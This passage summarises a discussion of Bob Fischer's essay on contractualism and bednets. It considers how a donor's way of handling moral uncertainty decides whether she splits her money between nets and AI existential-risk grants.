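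In a discussion of his essay on contractualism and nets, Bob Fischer said that anyone who gives views like contractualism any credence probably shouldn't put all resources into reducing existential risks such as extinction. He said he wasn't arguing that all resources should go to nets. Fischer thinks every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere, so he prefers actions that several theories support. One reader answered that the ex ante version of contractualism deserves almost no credence, because it can favour one identified person over any number of people nobody can identify.

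Whether Fischer is right depends on how a donor handles moral uncertainty as well as on her credences. The donor in the worked example, who gives contractualism a quarter of her credence, still spends the whole million on AI risk if she follows her favourite view or maximises expected choiceworthiness. Fischer's conclusion follows if she allocates some of the money according to each plausible view. It can also follow from maximising expected choiceworthiness if a funder is large enough to use up the best AI grants and further grants are less valuable than nets.
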